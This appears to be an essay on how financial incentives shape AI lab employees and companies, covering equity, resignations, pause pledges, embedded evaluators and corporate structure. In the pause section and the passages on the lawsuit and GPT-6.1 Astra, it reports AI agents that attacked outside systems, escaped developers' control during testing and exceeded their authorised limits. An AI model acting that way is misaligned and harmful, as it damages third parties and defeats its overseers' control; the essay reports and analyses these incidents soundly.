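Kokotajlo apparently kept his equity in the end. After Piper's report in May 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign the exit papers, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He also said he hadn't known about the clause, Getahun reported for Business Insider. OpenAI then removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the ban bound both sides, according to Quartz. OpenAI's promise to leave vested equity alone covered people who had never signed, including Kokotajlo. However, former employees could sell their shares only at events that OpenAI arranged, and OpenAI could exclude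 them.

What Kokotajlo's refusal shows about him depends on how much he expected to lose at the time, so it hardly matters that he kept the equity. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance that OpenAI would cancel $1.7 million in equity, his expected loss was about $1.4 million. A sympathetic reader talked of raising money to replace part of it, but only after Kokotajlo had refused. He answered that his family was fine and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

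His refusal to sign is better evidence of his motives than his resignation. Exhaustion or a better job could explain why someone leaves a company, but not why he would risk most of his savings after leaving. By signing, he would have given up little except the freedom to criticise OpenAI, so he must have valued that freedom highly. He probably wasn't trying to build a reputation, because the agreement was still secret and he could hardly have counted on becoming famous for refusing it.

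Most other departing employees gave in and signed. Some had only seven days to decide, according to Vox reporting quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics*. Many who signed may have cared about speaking freely, but not enough to risk losing most of what they owned.

### What Coxon gave up

Accounts differ on how long Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic when he resigned and what leaving cost him. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes his resignation thread, which mentions three years of research, but he spent most of that time at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees must stay for six months before any shares vest. He therefore left about two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI.

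Mills's headline says that Coxon "gave up his equity", but he gave up only equity he had not yet earned. The value of the grant isn't public, but suppose Anthropic had promised him $2 million in shares over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. By waiting two more months, he would have kept $250,000. The other $1.75 million was pay for three and a half years of work he had not yet done, and another employer might pay him as much for similar work, so calling this a $2 million sacrifice overstates what he gave up.

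Coxon was 27 and had worked at two leading developers on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He could probably have found another well-paid job quickly. Even so, his timing suggests that money wasn't the deciding factor in his leaving. If he had waited until early November, he would have received some shares just before Anthropic's listing, which the company had announced in June that it was preparing.

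His account also weakens the theory that he and Anthropic staged the resignation to promote the share sale, because he said he had no Anthropic shares, and Anthropic would know if that were false. He may have gained in other ways, including status, which is also a form of self-interest. His post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. His OpenAI shares gave him a possible reason to attack Anthropic, but little reason to write that neither company was acting responsibly.

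Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, according to a Wall Street Journal interview relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He didn't accuse his colleagues of greed, and his position is close to Kovarik's view that well-meaning people can run a dangerous company.

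*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, so anyone who judged the two men's opinions by whether they resigned would have wrongly concluded that they disagreed.

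### Should safety staff own shares?

Joe Carlsmith was nearly as pessimistic as Coxon when he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he estimated a chance of at least 10% that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help.

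A reader named Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting equity. Carlsmith might one day conclude that a version of Claude was unsafe to release, and Adam thought someone with that job should make sure he would not lose a fortune by saying so. Adam had earlier proposed that AI companies pay risk evaluators in cash.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He wrote that equity might bias his judgement, or simply make the best decision for him differ from the best decision for the world. But he planned to accept the shares for now because he wanted to be able to donate money, pay for his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He intended to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or see the shares lose value, and to reconsider if his role changed.

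He also pointed out that cash pay creates a conflict, because an employee who annoys people may lose her salary. To compare the two risks with invented figures, suppose an evaluator with $1 million in shares writes a report that delays a release and lowers the share price by 3 percent, losing her $30,000. Suppose the report also raises her chance of losing her job by 5 percentage points, and that she would then earn $250,000 a year instead of $550,000 for two years. That adds another $30,000 to her expected loss, so paying her in cash would remove only half of her financial reason to keep quiet. The same report would cost a colleague with $20 million in shares $600,000 in share value alone, so replacing shares with cash matters most for senior and early employees.

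If a company followed Adam's proposal by no longer giving safety staff shares, without raising their cash pay, many would take a large pay cut. Carlsmith worried that this would drive away good researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money, and who could earn more by making models more powerful. Paying them the full value of the shares in cash would avoid that problem but cost the company more cash. A company worth more than a trillion dollars could presumably afford this, since only a small number of people evaluate risks.

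Another argument for equity is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. A commenter on Carlsmith's post thought this could work inside a company, where a researcher could tell colleagues that she would lose money along with them. The commenter thought it would fail with the public, because outsiders struggle to tell what is good for a company and often assume that talk of extinction helps it. If an evaluator owned no shares, outsiders would not have to work out whether her warning was good for the company's share price to know whether she gained from it.

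An Anthropic employee who owns shares said they had little effect on his decisions. He could not recall ever thinking about their value when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them, which research on self-serving bias would also suggest. The employee accepted that outsiders had no particular reason to believe him. He thought his friends, his colleagues and his wish to keep a prestigious job biased him far more than the shares did, and guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected people's views at least ten times as much as their equity.

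If he is right, taking away the shares would leave most of the bias in place. But a company can change how it pays people much more easily than it can change whom they socialize with. Adam added that AI risks are so hard to measure that an evaluator will rarely face an obvious choice between her money and human survival. She is more likely to have to interpret an ambiguous result, and even an honest person can talk herself into the interpretation that suits her.

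### Money promised to charity

Several people in the discussion thought donations could justify accepting equity. The employee who defended his own shares had pledged half of them to charity, but he acknowledged that the shares were still a source of bias. Someone who expects her shares to pay for malaria treatment or AI safety research has an unselfish reason to want the company to prosper.

Anthropic's donation scheme strengthens that reason. According to a comment in the same discussion, the company matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter. The table shows the effect on someone with $10 million in shares, assuming that the company's contribution rises and falls with the share price.

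| $ million | Kept by the employee | Her donation | Added by Anthropic | Total that depends on the share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Later employee, full pledge | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Early employee, full pledge | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The early employee has halved her personal stake, but two and a half times as much money as before now depends on Anthropic's success. If the share price falls by 10 percent, she loses $500,000 and her charities lose $2 million. The pledge would make a selfish person less biased, but it might make a generous person more biased, because she would now have reason to favour the company for her charities' sake as well as her own.

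The employee with the pledge also argued that his own shares hardly mattered. Many colleagues planned to give to the same causes, he said, so he would have had about 99 percent as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he had owned no shares. He thought most people reading his comment were in a similar position.

This is a good argument against worrying about one person's shares, but it makes the wider problem worse. Chris Olah said the world needs outside critics whom the companies' incentives don't influence. If some of those critics work for charities that hope for donations from Anthropic's staff, they also have something to lose when Anthropic's shares fall. To avoid this, a critic would have to find other donors as well as decline to own shares.

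### Pay, retention and moves between companies

Ordinary staff at frontier developers earn enough for these conflicts of interest to matter. A commenter under Carlsmith's post said Anthropic was offering mid-level engineers and researchers about $550,000 a year in late 2025.

The most sought-after researchers can get far more, though the largest figures are disputed. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta that month, denied receiving one. That summer, Dario Amodei said that Meta had approached many people at Anthropic and that many had turned it down.

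The employees who turned down these fortunes may have acted out of self-interest, because they had reason to expect another fortune if they stayed. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $1.1 trillion in November 2026, some eighteen times as much. Individual shares rose by less because the company issued new ones in between, but someone who refused an offer worth three times her Anthropic shares would still have come out well ahead. Some employees probably stayed out of loyalty to the mission and others because they expected the shares to rise, and both groups became rich.

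Retention figures have the same weakness. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire put Anthropic's two-year retention rate at 80 percent, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse. Coxon made that move because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and others may have done the same. But Anthropic was also smaller and growing faster, so a new employee's shares had more room to rise. The figures also predate the share sale, which makes it easier for staff to cash out and leave.

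Companies also change how much it costs employees to leave. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped making new hires wait before their first shares vested (Fortune, 2025). If Anthropic had had the same policy, Coxon could have left with four months' worth of shares. OpenAI made the change while competing for talent, presumably to attract people who were nervous about taking a new job. It also means that new hires who leave early, whether on principle or to join a rival, lose less money.

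The rate of departures from one OpenAI team may be more revealing. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He had left over safety himself, so he was not a neutral observer, and his estimate doesn't show why each of the others left. But it suggests that pay was not enough to keep many of them, even at a company whose value was rising quickly.

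### What gets in the way of responsible-AI work

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. It gives a much broader view of how staff experience their employers' incentives than the famous resignations, which involve a handful of people at two companies.

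The team started with 45 papers it already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until no new ones turned up. It included only peer-reviewed studies that gathered evidence from people in industry, and it stopped collecting in August 2025. Two members took notes on each study's methods and findings and sorted them into themes, which the whole team discussed and revised. Interviews were the most common method, appearing in 106 of the studies, with 27 participants on average. Only two studies ran controlled experiments.

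More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed and often worked within deadlines and budgets set by model developers or product teams, which left time only for superficial checks. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Staff took on extra duties and burned out, and some of their colleagues chose other projects because those had more resources. Start-ups usually had even less room for such work than large companies.

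These findings fit the view that incentives shape what companies do even when their staff mean well. The people in the studies generally wanted to do more than their employers allowed. However, interviewees may prefer to blame their managers for poor work, and people who volunteer for a study of responsible AI probably care about it more than most. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which sells AI, although that would give them little reason to exaggerate how badly companies behave. Much of the evidence concerns problems such as biased hiring software, so it may not apply to the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

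The review also found that more than 120 studies reported staff lacking the knowledge or training the work required, an obstacle that has little to do with motives. In one study, participants tried to make a model treat women and men fairly by deleting the data about sex, which doesn't work if other data reveal it indirectly. In another, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding what the measures meant. An outsider who assumed self-interest might mistake a meaningless test for safety-washing when the person who ran it had misunderstood it.

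Incentives can also help. Some companies now count good documentation of a model's behaviour when they assess an employee's performance, which has kept people doing tedious work that they used to do only if they felt like it. Staff also win support for their work by telling managers that a law requires it, or soon will, which they find especially effective at companies with strong legal departments. A rule written on the assumption that companies are selfish can therefore help employees who want to do the work for other reasons.

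Many practitioners also tell their leaders that responsible AI is profitable because it protects the brand, keeps customers' trust and avoids lawsuits. Some business scholars want companies to make this argument central to their strategy. But Deng and colleagues cite studies in which it weakened the work, with companies adopting fairness tools mainly for publicity or applying ethical practices only where these suited the business. Practitioners said that arguments from profit tended to produce superficial compliance.

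Suppose a team persuades its managers to pay $200,000 for a safety test because it will prevent $500,000 in lost sales. The next year, the team wants an equally expensive test for a harm that customers would never notice. By the standard the team taught its managers, the second test wastes $200,000. The managers may also cancel the first test if a cheaper advertising campaign would protect sales equally well. They need not have become worse people to make either decision, but the team has lost the chance to argue that the company should prevent harm for its own sake.

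It can make sense for safety staff to mention profit. Leo Gao's account of OpenAI suggests that some safety work wins support only because it is also useful to the company, and a test run for commercial reasons can still find a dangerous flaw. But relying on that argument alone is dangerous, because there may be no customer willing to pay to avoid the most serious risks. Some of the studies in the review recommend giving staff a way to raise concerns outside the company when their managers won't listen.

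### Refusals and silence that outsiders never see

Public resignations are a poor sample of how staff behave. Imagine a company with 1,000 employees, of whom 200 think it is being reckless. Ten resign over it, but newspapers report only on the four who say why in public. Another thirty refuse to work on a particular project, and their managers quietly give them other work. The remaining 160 do as their managers ask.

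Those four don't show that staff generally put conscience before money, nor does the fact that 99 percent of employees stayed show the opposite. Both conclusions would be wrong about the 30 who refused without leaving, and neither would help identify which of the 160 stayed for the money, which hoped to change the company, and which were unsure of their own judgement.

Exit agreements have hidden what some former staff thought of their companies. Until May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing might have been content, or might have signed away the right to complain. William Saunders, who left the company's Superalignment team that February, answered "no comment" when asked why. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic also used secret agreements not to criticise the company, though it has stopped and no longer enforces the old ones. The silence of people who left either company in those years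 is therefore weak evidence that they approved of it.

People who never join are even harder to count. Gao thought that many people who fear extinction refuse to work at OpenAI. They may each be giving up $550,000 a year, but they don't appear in retention figures or have resignation letters to publish. Refusals of rival offers, by contrast, tend to become public when an employer wants to boast about them, as Amodei did.

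Open letters reveal somewhat more, because people can sign them and keep their jobs. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports doing so. But a missing signature, like a decision to stay, can have many explanations. One of Carlsmith's readers could not find Carlsmith's name on the statement and asked him why, since he seemed to agree with its aim.

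The size of the staff also matters when interpreting letters such as "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared in July 2026. OpenAI employed about 4,500 people that year, so 90 signatures from its staff (an invented number) would represent 2 percent of them. That would be a minimum for the share who agreed, because others might agree but be afraid to sign. The 96 percent who signed the letter supporting Altman could more easily be an overestimate of the share who agreed, because signing it pleased colleagues and protected the value of the signers' shares. Signing a letter that might lower the value of one's own shares is better evidence of sincerity, but only slightly, because one more name is unlikely to affect the price.

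The companies could produce much better evidence from their own records. If resignations clustered in the weeks after shares vested, that would show that money affects when people leave. Mills notes that most earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably collected their shares first. But a person who waits two months for her shares and then resigns in protest may be just as sincere as one who doesn't wait. Someone would have to survey staff anonymously to find out how many would never resign, whatever the financial terms, and how many would have left long ago if they could have afforded to.

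## How AI companies act when safety and profit conflict

Safety staff can object or resign, but their employer decides whether to delay a release, keep a promise or support a law. Three models lead to different expectations about those decisions. In the profit model, a company does whatever earns it the most money over time. In the mission model, it puts its stated purpose first even when that costs it money. In the mixed model, it pursues both until competition forces a choice, and then it keeps up with its rivals.

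Suppose a company is considering whether to delay a new AI system. Let C be the profit it would lose by waiting, and R what waiting would save it in lawsuits, lost customers and stolen secrets. Let H be the expected harm to other people that the delay would prevent, and w the weight the company gives that harm compared with its own money. It prefers to delay if

R + wH > C

In the profit model, w is zero, so the company delays only if R is larger than C. In the mission model, w is at least 1. In the mixed model, w is above zero, but to delay, the company must also be able to bear the net loss, C − R, without falling behind.

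If C is $500 million, R is $300 million and H is $1 billion, the profit model predicts a release and the mission model predicts a delay. The mixed model with w at one half also predicts a delay, provided the company can afford to lose $200 million. It might not be able to if it has a strong rival. If R were $600 million, all three models would predict a delay, so a delay wouldn't show outsiders which model was right.

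| | Profit model | Mission model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Only when going ahead would cost the company more | Even when rivals carry on | When the company can afford it, or rivals pause too |
| Pledges | Kept while cheap or useful | Kept when they become expensive | Kept until a rival threatens to get ahead |
| Lobbying | For rules that hurt rivals more | For strict rules, including ones that cost it money | For rules that bind its rivals as well |

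A company that thinks its rivals are more dangerous than itself can describe almost any decision as serving its mission. To keep the mission model testable, researchers should count a broken pledge as evidence against it unless the company named the exception when it made the pledge.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more capable. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

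Keeping the pledge could have been very expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, so a pause that kept revenue flat for that quarter would have cost about $5.3 billion. There is also a public-spirited argument for the change, that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone while less careful ones go ahead.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let the company consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. By 2026 it was enough for a competitor to be close behind, which is normal in the industry. This change counts against the mission model, and the new condition closely matches the mixed model.

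In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and put a $200 million contract at risk. The profit model doesn't easily explain that refusal, since accepting the terms would have been easier. The mixed model can explain both decisions, because Anthropic could withstand losing the contract but perhaps not losing its place at the frontier.

### Pauses that all three models predict

After its agents attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After another incident in September, it paused further training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. After incidents of its own, Anthropic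 stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

Neither company has published what the pauses cost. OpenAI reportedly forecast $35 billion of revenue for 2026. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10 percent, delaying it two weeks would cost about $135 million. An open-ended pause could cost far more, so the September decision is better evidence of restraint than the August one. However, OpenAI alone decides when its safeguards are good enough.

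Both companies said they were acting for safety, but a purely selfish company would also have had good reasons to stop. An AI developer has valuable secrets on its own computers, and customers don't want software that attacks strangers. Legal action was also a threat, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his claim that the main attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

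Bonta also called that attack one of 80 known incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these were cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state wants each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation. If each incident counted as one violation, the two named defendants, OpenAI's business and its nonprofit foundation, would owe $400,000 in total. But courts have some freedom to decide what counts as a violation, and if they counted each of a million misled users, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant.

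Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit singled out his company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. A win for the state would show that OpenAI broke the law, but not necessarily that it did so out of greed, since companies can also break the law through incompetence.

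OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported this, citing the Wall Street Journal, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI gave up the income from a new flagship but still had a new product to sell, because it released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product. A business would probably cancel its subscription if it asked an agent to tidy a database and the agent entered a supplier's computers.

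Meta delayed a model in its Muse series, and Mark Zuckerberg gave safety and security as the reasons. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he mentioned the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. The example supported his argument by implying that companies can be trusted to slow down by themselves. Meta may well have had a serious problem with the model, but his remark is weak evidence that the company gave up profit for the public's sake.

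### OpenAI's conversion and its postponed listing

OpenAI used to limit how much its investors could earn, with anything above the limit going to its nonprofit. In October 2025 it abolished the limits when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares instead. OpenAI said it needed the simpler structure to raise the large sums its mission required. Investors also wanted the change. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could have cut its planned investment by $10 billion or more if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

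The original plan would have gone further by ending the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI abandoned that part in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The mission model doesn't explain why OpenAI proposed to give up nonprofit control, but the other two models do. They also fit the fact that OpenAI gave way only when officials with legal power over it objected.

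Sam Altman now defends the nonprofit's role. In September 2026 he told Fortune that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure because it sometimes had to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. His example was the decision not to list its shares in 2026, which he called "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month he added that a listing might push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, but that waiting too long would be "bad for the world" (Raj, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*).

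OpenAI seems to have given up little by delaying its listing, and it was already leaning towards a delay before Altman gave safety as the reason. Ma recalls a New York Times report from June that OpenAI might wait until 2027, partly because SpaceX's shares had fallen after its own listing. War with Iran had also unsettled markets. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She said the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility.

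Altman's argument that going public would add pressure may still be right, because a public company reports every quarter to investors who can sell immediately. But OpenAI was also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, and private investors want a return too.

In the Fortune interview, Altman also called it unacceptable to take "like a 10% chance of killing everybody" by the end of the decade. If he thinks the danger is anywhere near that large, postponing a share sale is a tiny response. The mission model would then predict that OpenAI would stop altogether, unless its leaders believed that stopping while rivals continued wouldn't reduce the danger. If they did believe that, a company that puts its mission first would behave much like one that fits the mixed model, and the best test would be whether it slows down once its rivals agree to do the same.

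### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei proposed something close to that test on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and he proposed three steps: putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Altman agreed with the essay the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms.

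The first step is by far the cheapest. Anthropic expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on evaluation with its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is about $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. The company made the expensive steps depend on what others do. Mowshowitz concluded from its share prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

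He also thinks the prospectus understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety. But a company that expected to sacrifice profits would have a legal reason to tell investors, so the cautious wording is some evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect to sacrifice much.

Altman suggested in September that the leading companies might soon announce a pact to slow down, but they do not appear to have done so. At the end of that month, several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord therefore repeats the part of Amodei's proposal that requires little sacrifice from the companies. Only a pact to slow down would show whether Anthropic meant the rest.

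### Have the companies let evaluators in?

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access, and can watch a model during training and question the people building it. Anthropic has largely kept its promise to admit one. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work.

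CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

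Anthropic accepted these terms a month before it sold shares to the public. At the company's later market value of about $1.4 trillion, a critical report that lowered the share price by 1 percent would cost shareholders about $14 billion. A company that cared only about the proceeds of the sale might have waited until December. However, according to CNA's report, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Breaking Amodei's very public promise would also have looked bad to investors. Companies also have a commercial reason to welcome evaluators, whom they present as a way to make AI safe without slowing it down.

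Another problem is that AI companies choose their own evaluators. More than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with AI companies and receive no payment that depends on their findings, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little reason to alarm those businesses. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks and others have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

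In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has only six weeks to check whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

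*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of organisations but concluded that these short projects were less than Altman had promised. The restrictions on publishing are also tighter than those on METR at Anthropic. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. So if an engineer told Apollo that her manager had ignored a warning, the report might mention only that OpenAI had refused to confirm some information.

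OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. OpenAI wrote only that the work "also" supported its commitments under the accord, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in treating the link as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act. California's lawsuit can't have prompted the assessments, because Bonta filed it on the day of OpenAI's announcement, three days after Transluce published its agreement. But his office had subpoenaed OpenAI in October, so the company already knew that it might have to defend its safety record in court.

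OpenAI has therefore kept part of its promise, and it may yet keep the rest, since it calls these projects a first phase. The difference between the two companies is hard to explain with the profit model, because both had much the same commercial reasons to admit evaluators. Anthropic may care more about the mission, or it may have needed the good publicity more in the month before its listing.

### Can a company's structure restrain profit?

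Both companies adopted unusual structures to protect their missions from investors. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, a 2017 paper by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, explains why a company might need protecting even if its shareholders are decent people. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a careful AI developer and make it more profitable by skipping safety tests. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $50,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. She will refuse only if she thinks her shares have more than a 2 percent chance of deciding the outcome. In a company with millions of shareholders the chance is far smaller, so she and the other shareholders sell.

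A company's directors may skip safety tests themselves so that no takeover bidder can offer shareholders more by skipping them. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise profit. The two economists call the result "amoral drift", and one of their remedies is to take power away from ordinary shareholders.

Anthropic gave its founders a majority of the votes on most matters, so no bidder can take control by buying the public's shares. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), which criticizes the prospectus, complains that public shareholders will have no voice in how the company is run. They do have votes, but the founders can outvote them on most matters. Someone worried about amoral drift would consider this a strength, since shareholders in a listed company are the people most likely to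 demand profit.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such protections guard against the wrong people. AI companies depend on scarce researchers and on technology giants that supply computing power, and they pay or attract both with a stake in future profits. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, can get their way without votes by threatening to leave or to stop supplying the company. Its main example is Altman's return in 2023, when Microsoft and OpenAI's staff defeated a board that had no duty to investors. The chapter predicts that Anthropic will drift towards profit as well.

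This theory explains the events at OpenAI better than one that looks only at shareholders. It is less convincing about staff in general, because some employees with shares have resigned over safety or asked their companies to slow down. Its prediction about suppliers is easier to accept. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and a company that has committed to nearly $900 billion of purchases and leases can't easily decide to earn less.

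Anthropic's main protection against drift is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the board. The trust did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. The directors it had chosen either agreed with the change or could not prevent it. The trust's power should grow as the founders leave. According to International Business Times, if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but he thinks its members are better suited to good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

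Mikhail Samin, who campaigns about the risks of AI, argued in a LessWrong post that Anthropic's leaders had misled people about the company's commitments and lobbied to weaken regulation, and that nobody should trust the company unless its governance changes. His argument about broken commitments looks stronger since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic's decision to let METR in as an evaluator is evidence against his view, though evaluators can only report what they find and cannot stop a release. Anthropic generally responds to such distrust by saying that it remains responsible for safety and that evaluators make it easier for others to verify that it is meeting that responsibility.

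Samin's readers disagreed about what the company's record implies. One thought that almost anyone offered billions of dollars would find reasons to abandon their principles, so nobody should have expected better of Amodei or Altman. Another replied that most people would refuse to risk other people's lives for money, and that the people who run AI companies are unusual. Choosing different leaders could solve much of the problem if the second reader is right. But if the first is right, new leaders would soon behave like the old ones, and Anthropic's structure has a serious weakness, because for now it gives most of the votes to the seven people with the most money at stake.

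## What the assumption does to trust and to policy

Samin's readers were guessing how money affects other people. Psychologists have tested how accurate such guesses are and found that, on average, people expect others to be more selfish than those others say they are.

### Guessing other people's motives

In 1998 Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood. Experimental History's *Startling differences between humans* reports that 63 percent said they would do it for free and 73 percent for $15, a difference that could be due to chance. The students guessed that 32 percent of their peers would do it for free and 62 percent for $15. They expected the money to raise the share of donors by 30 percentage points, three times the increase in their own answers.

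The original study was small, but Lyu, Ho and colleagues repeated it with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain (*Self-interest Is Overestimated*, 2021). They found the same error, and its size was a little under 0.6 standard deviations. They also repeated a study in which people exaggerated how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking rules, and found an error of about 0.8 standard deviations.

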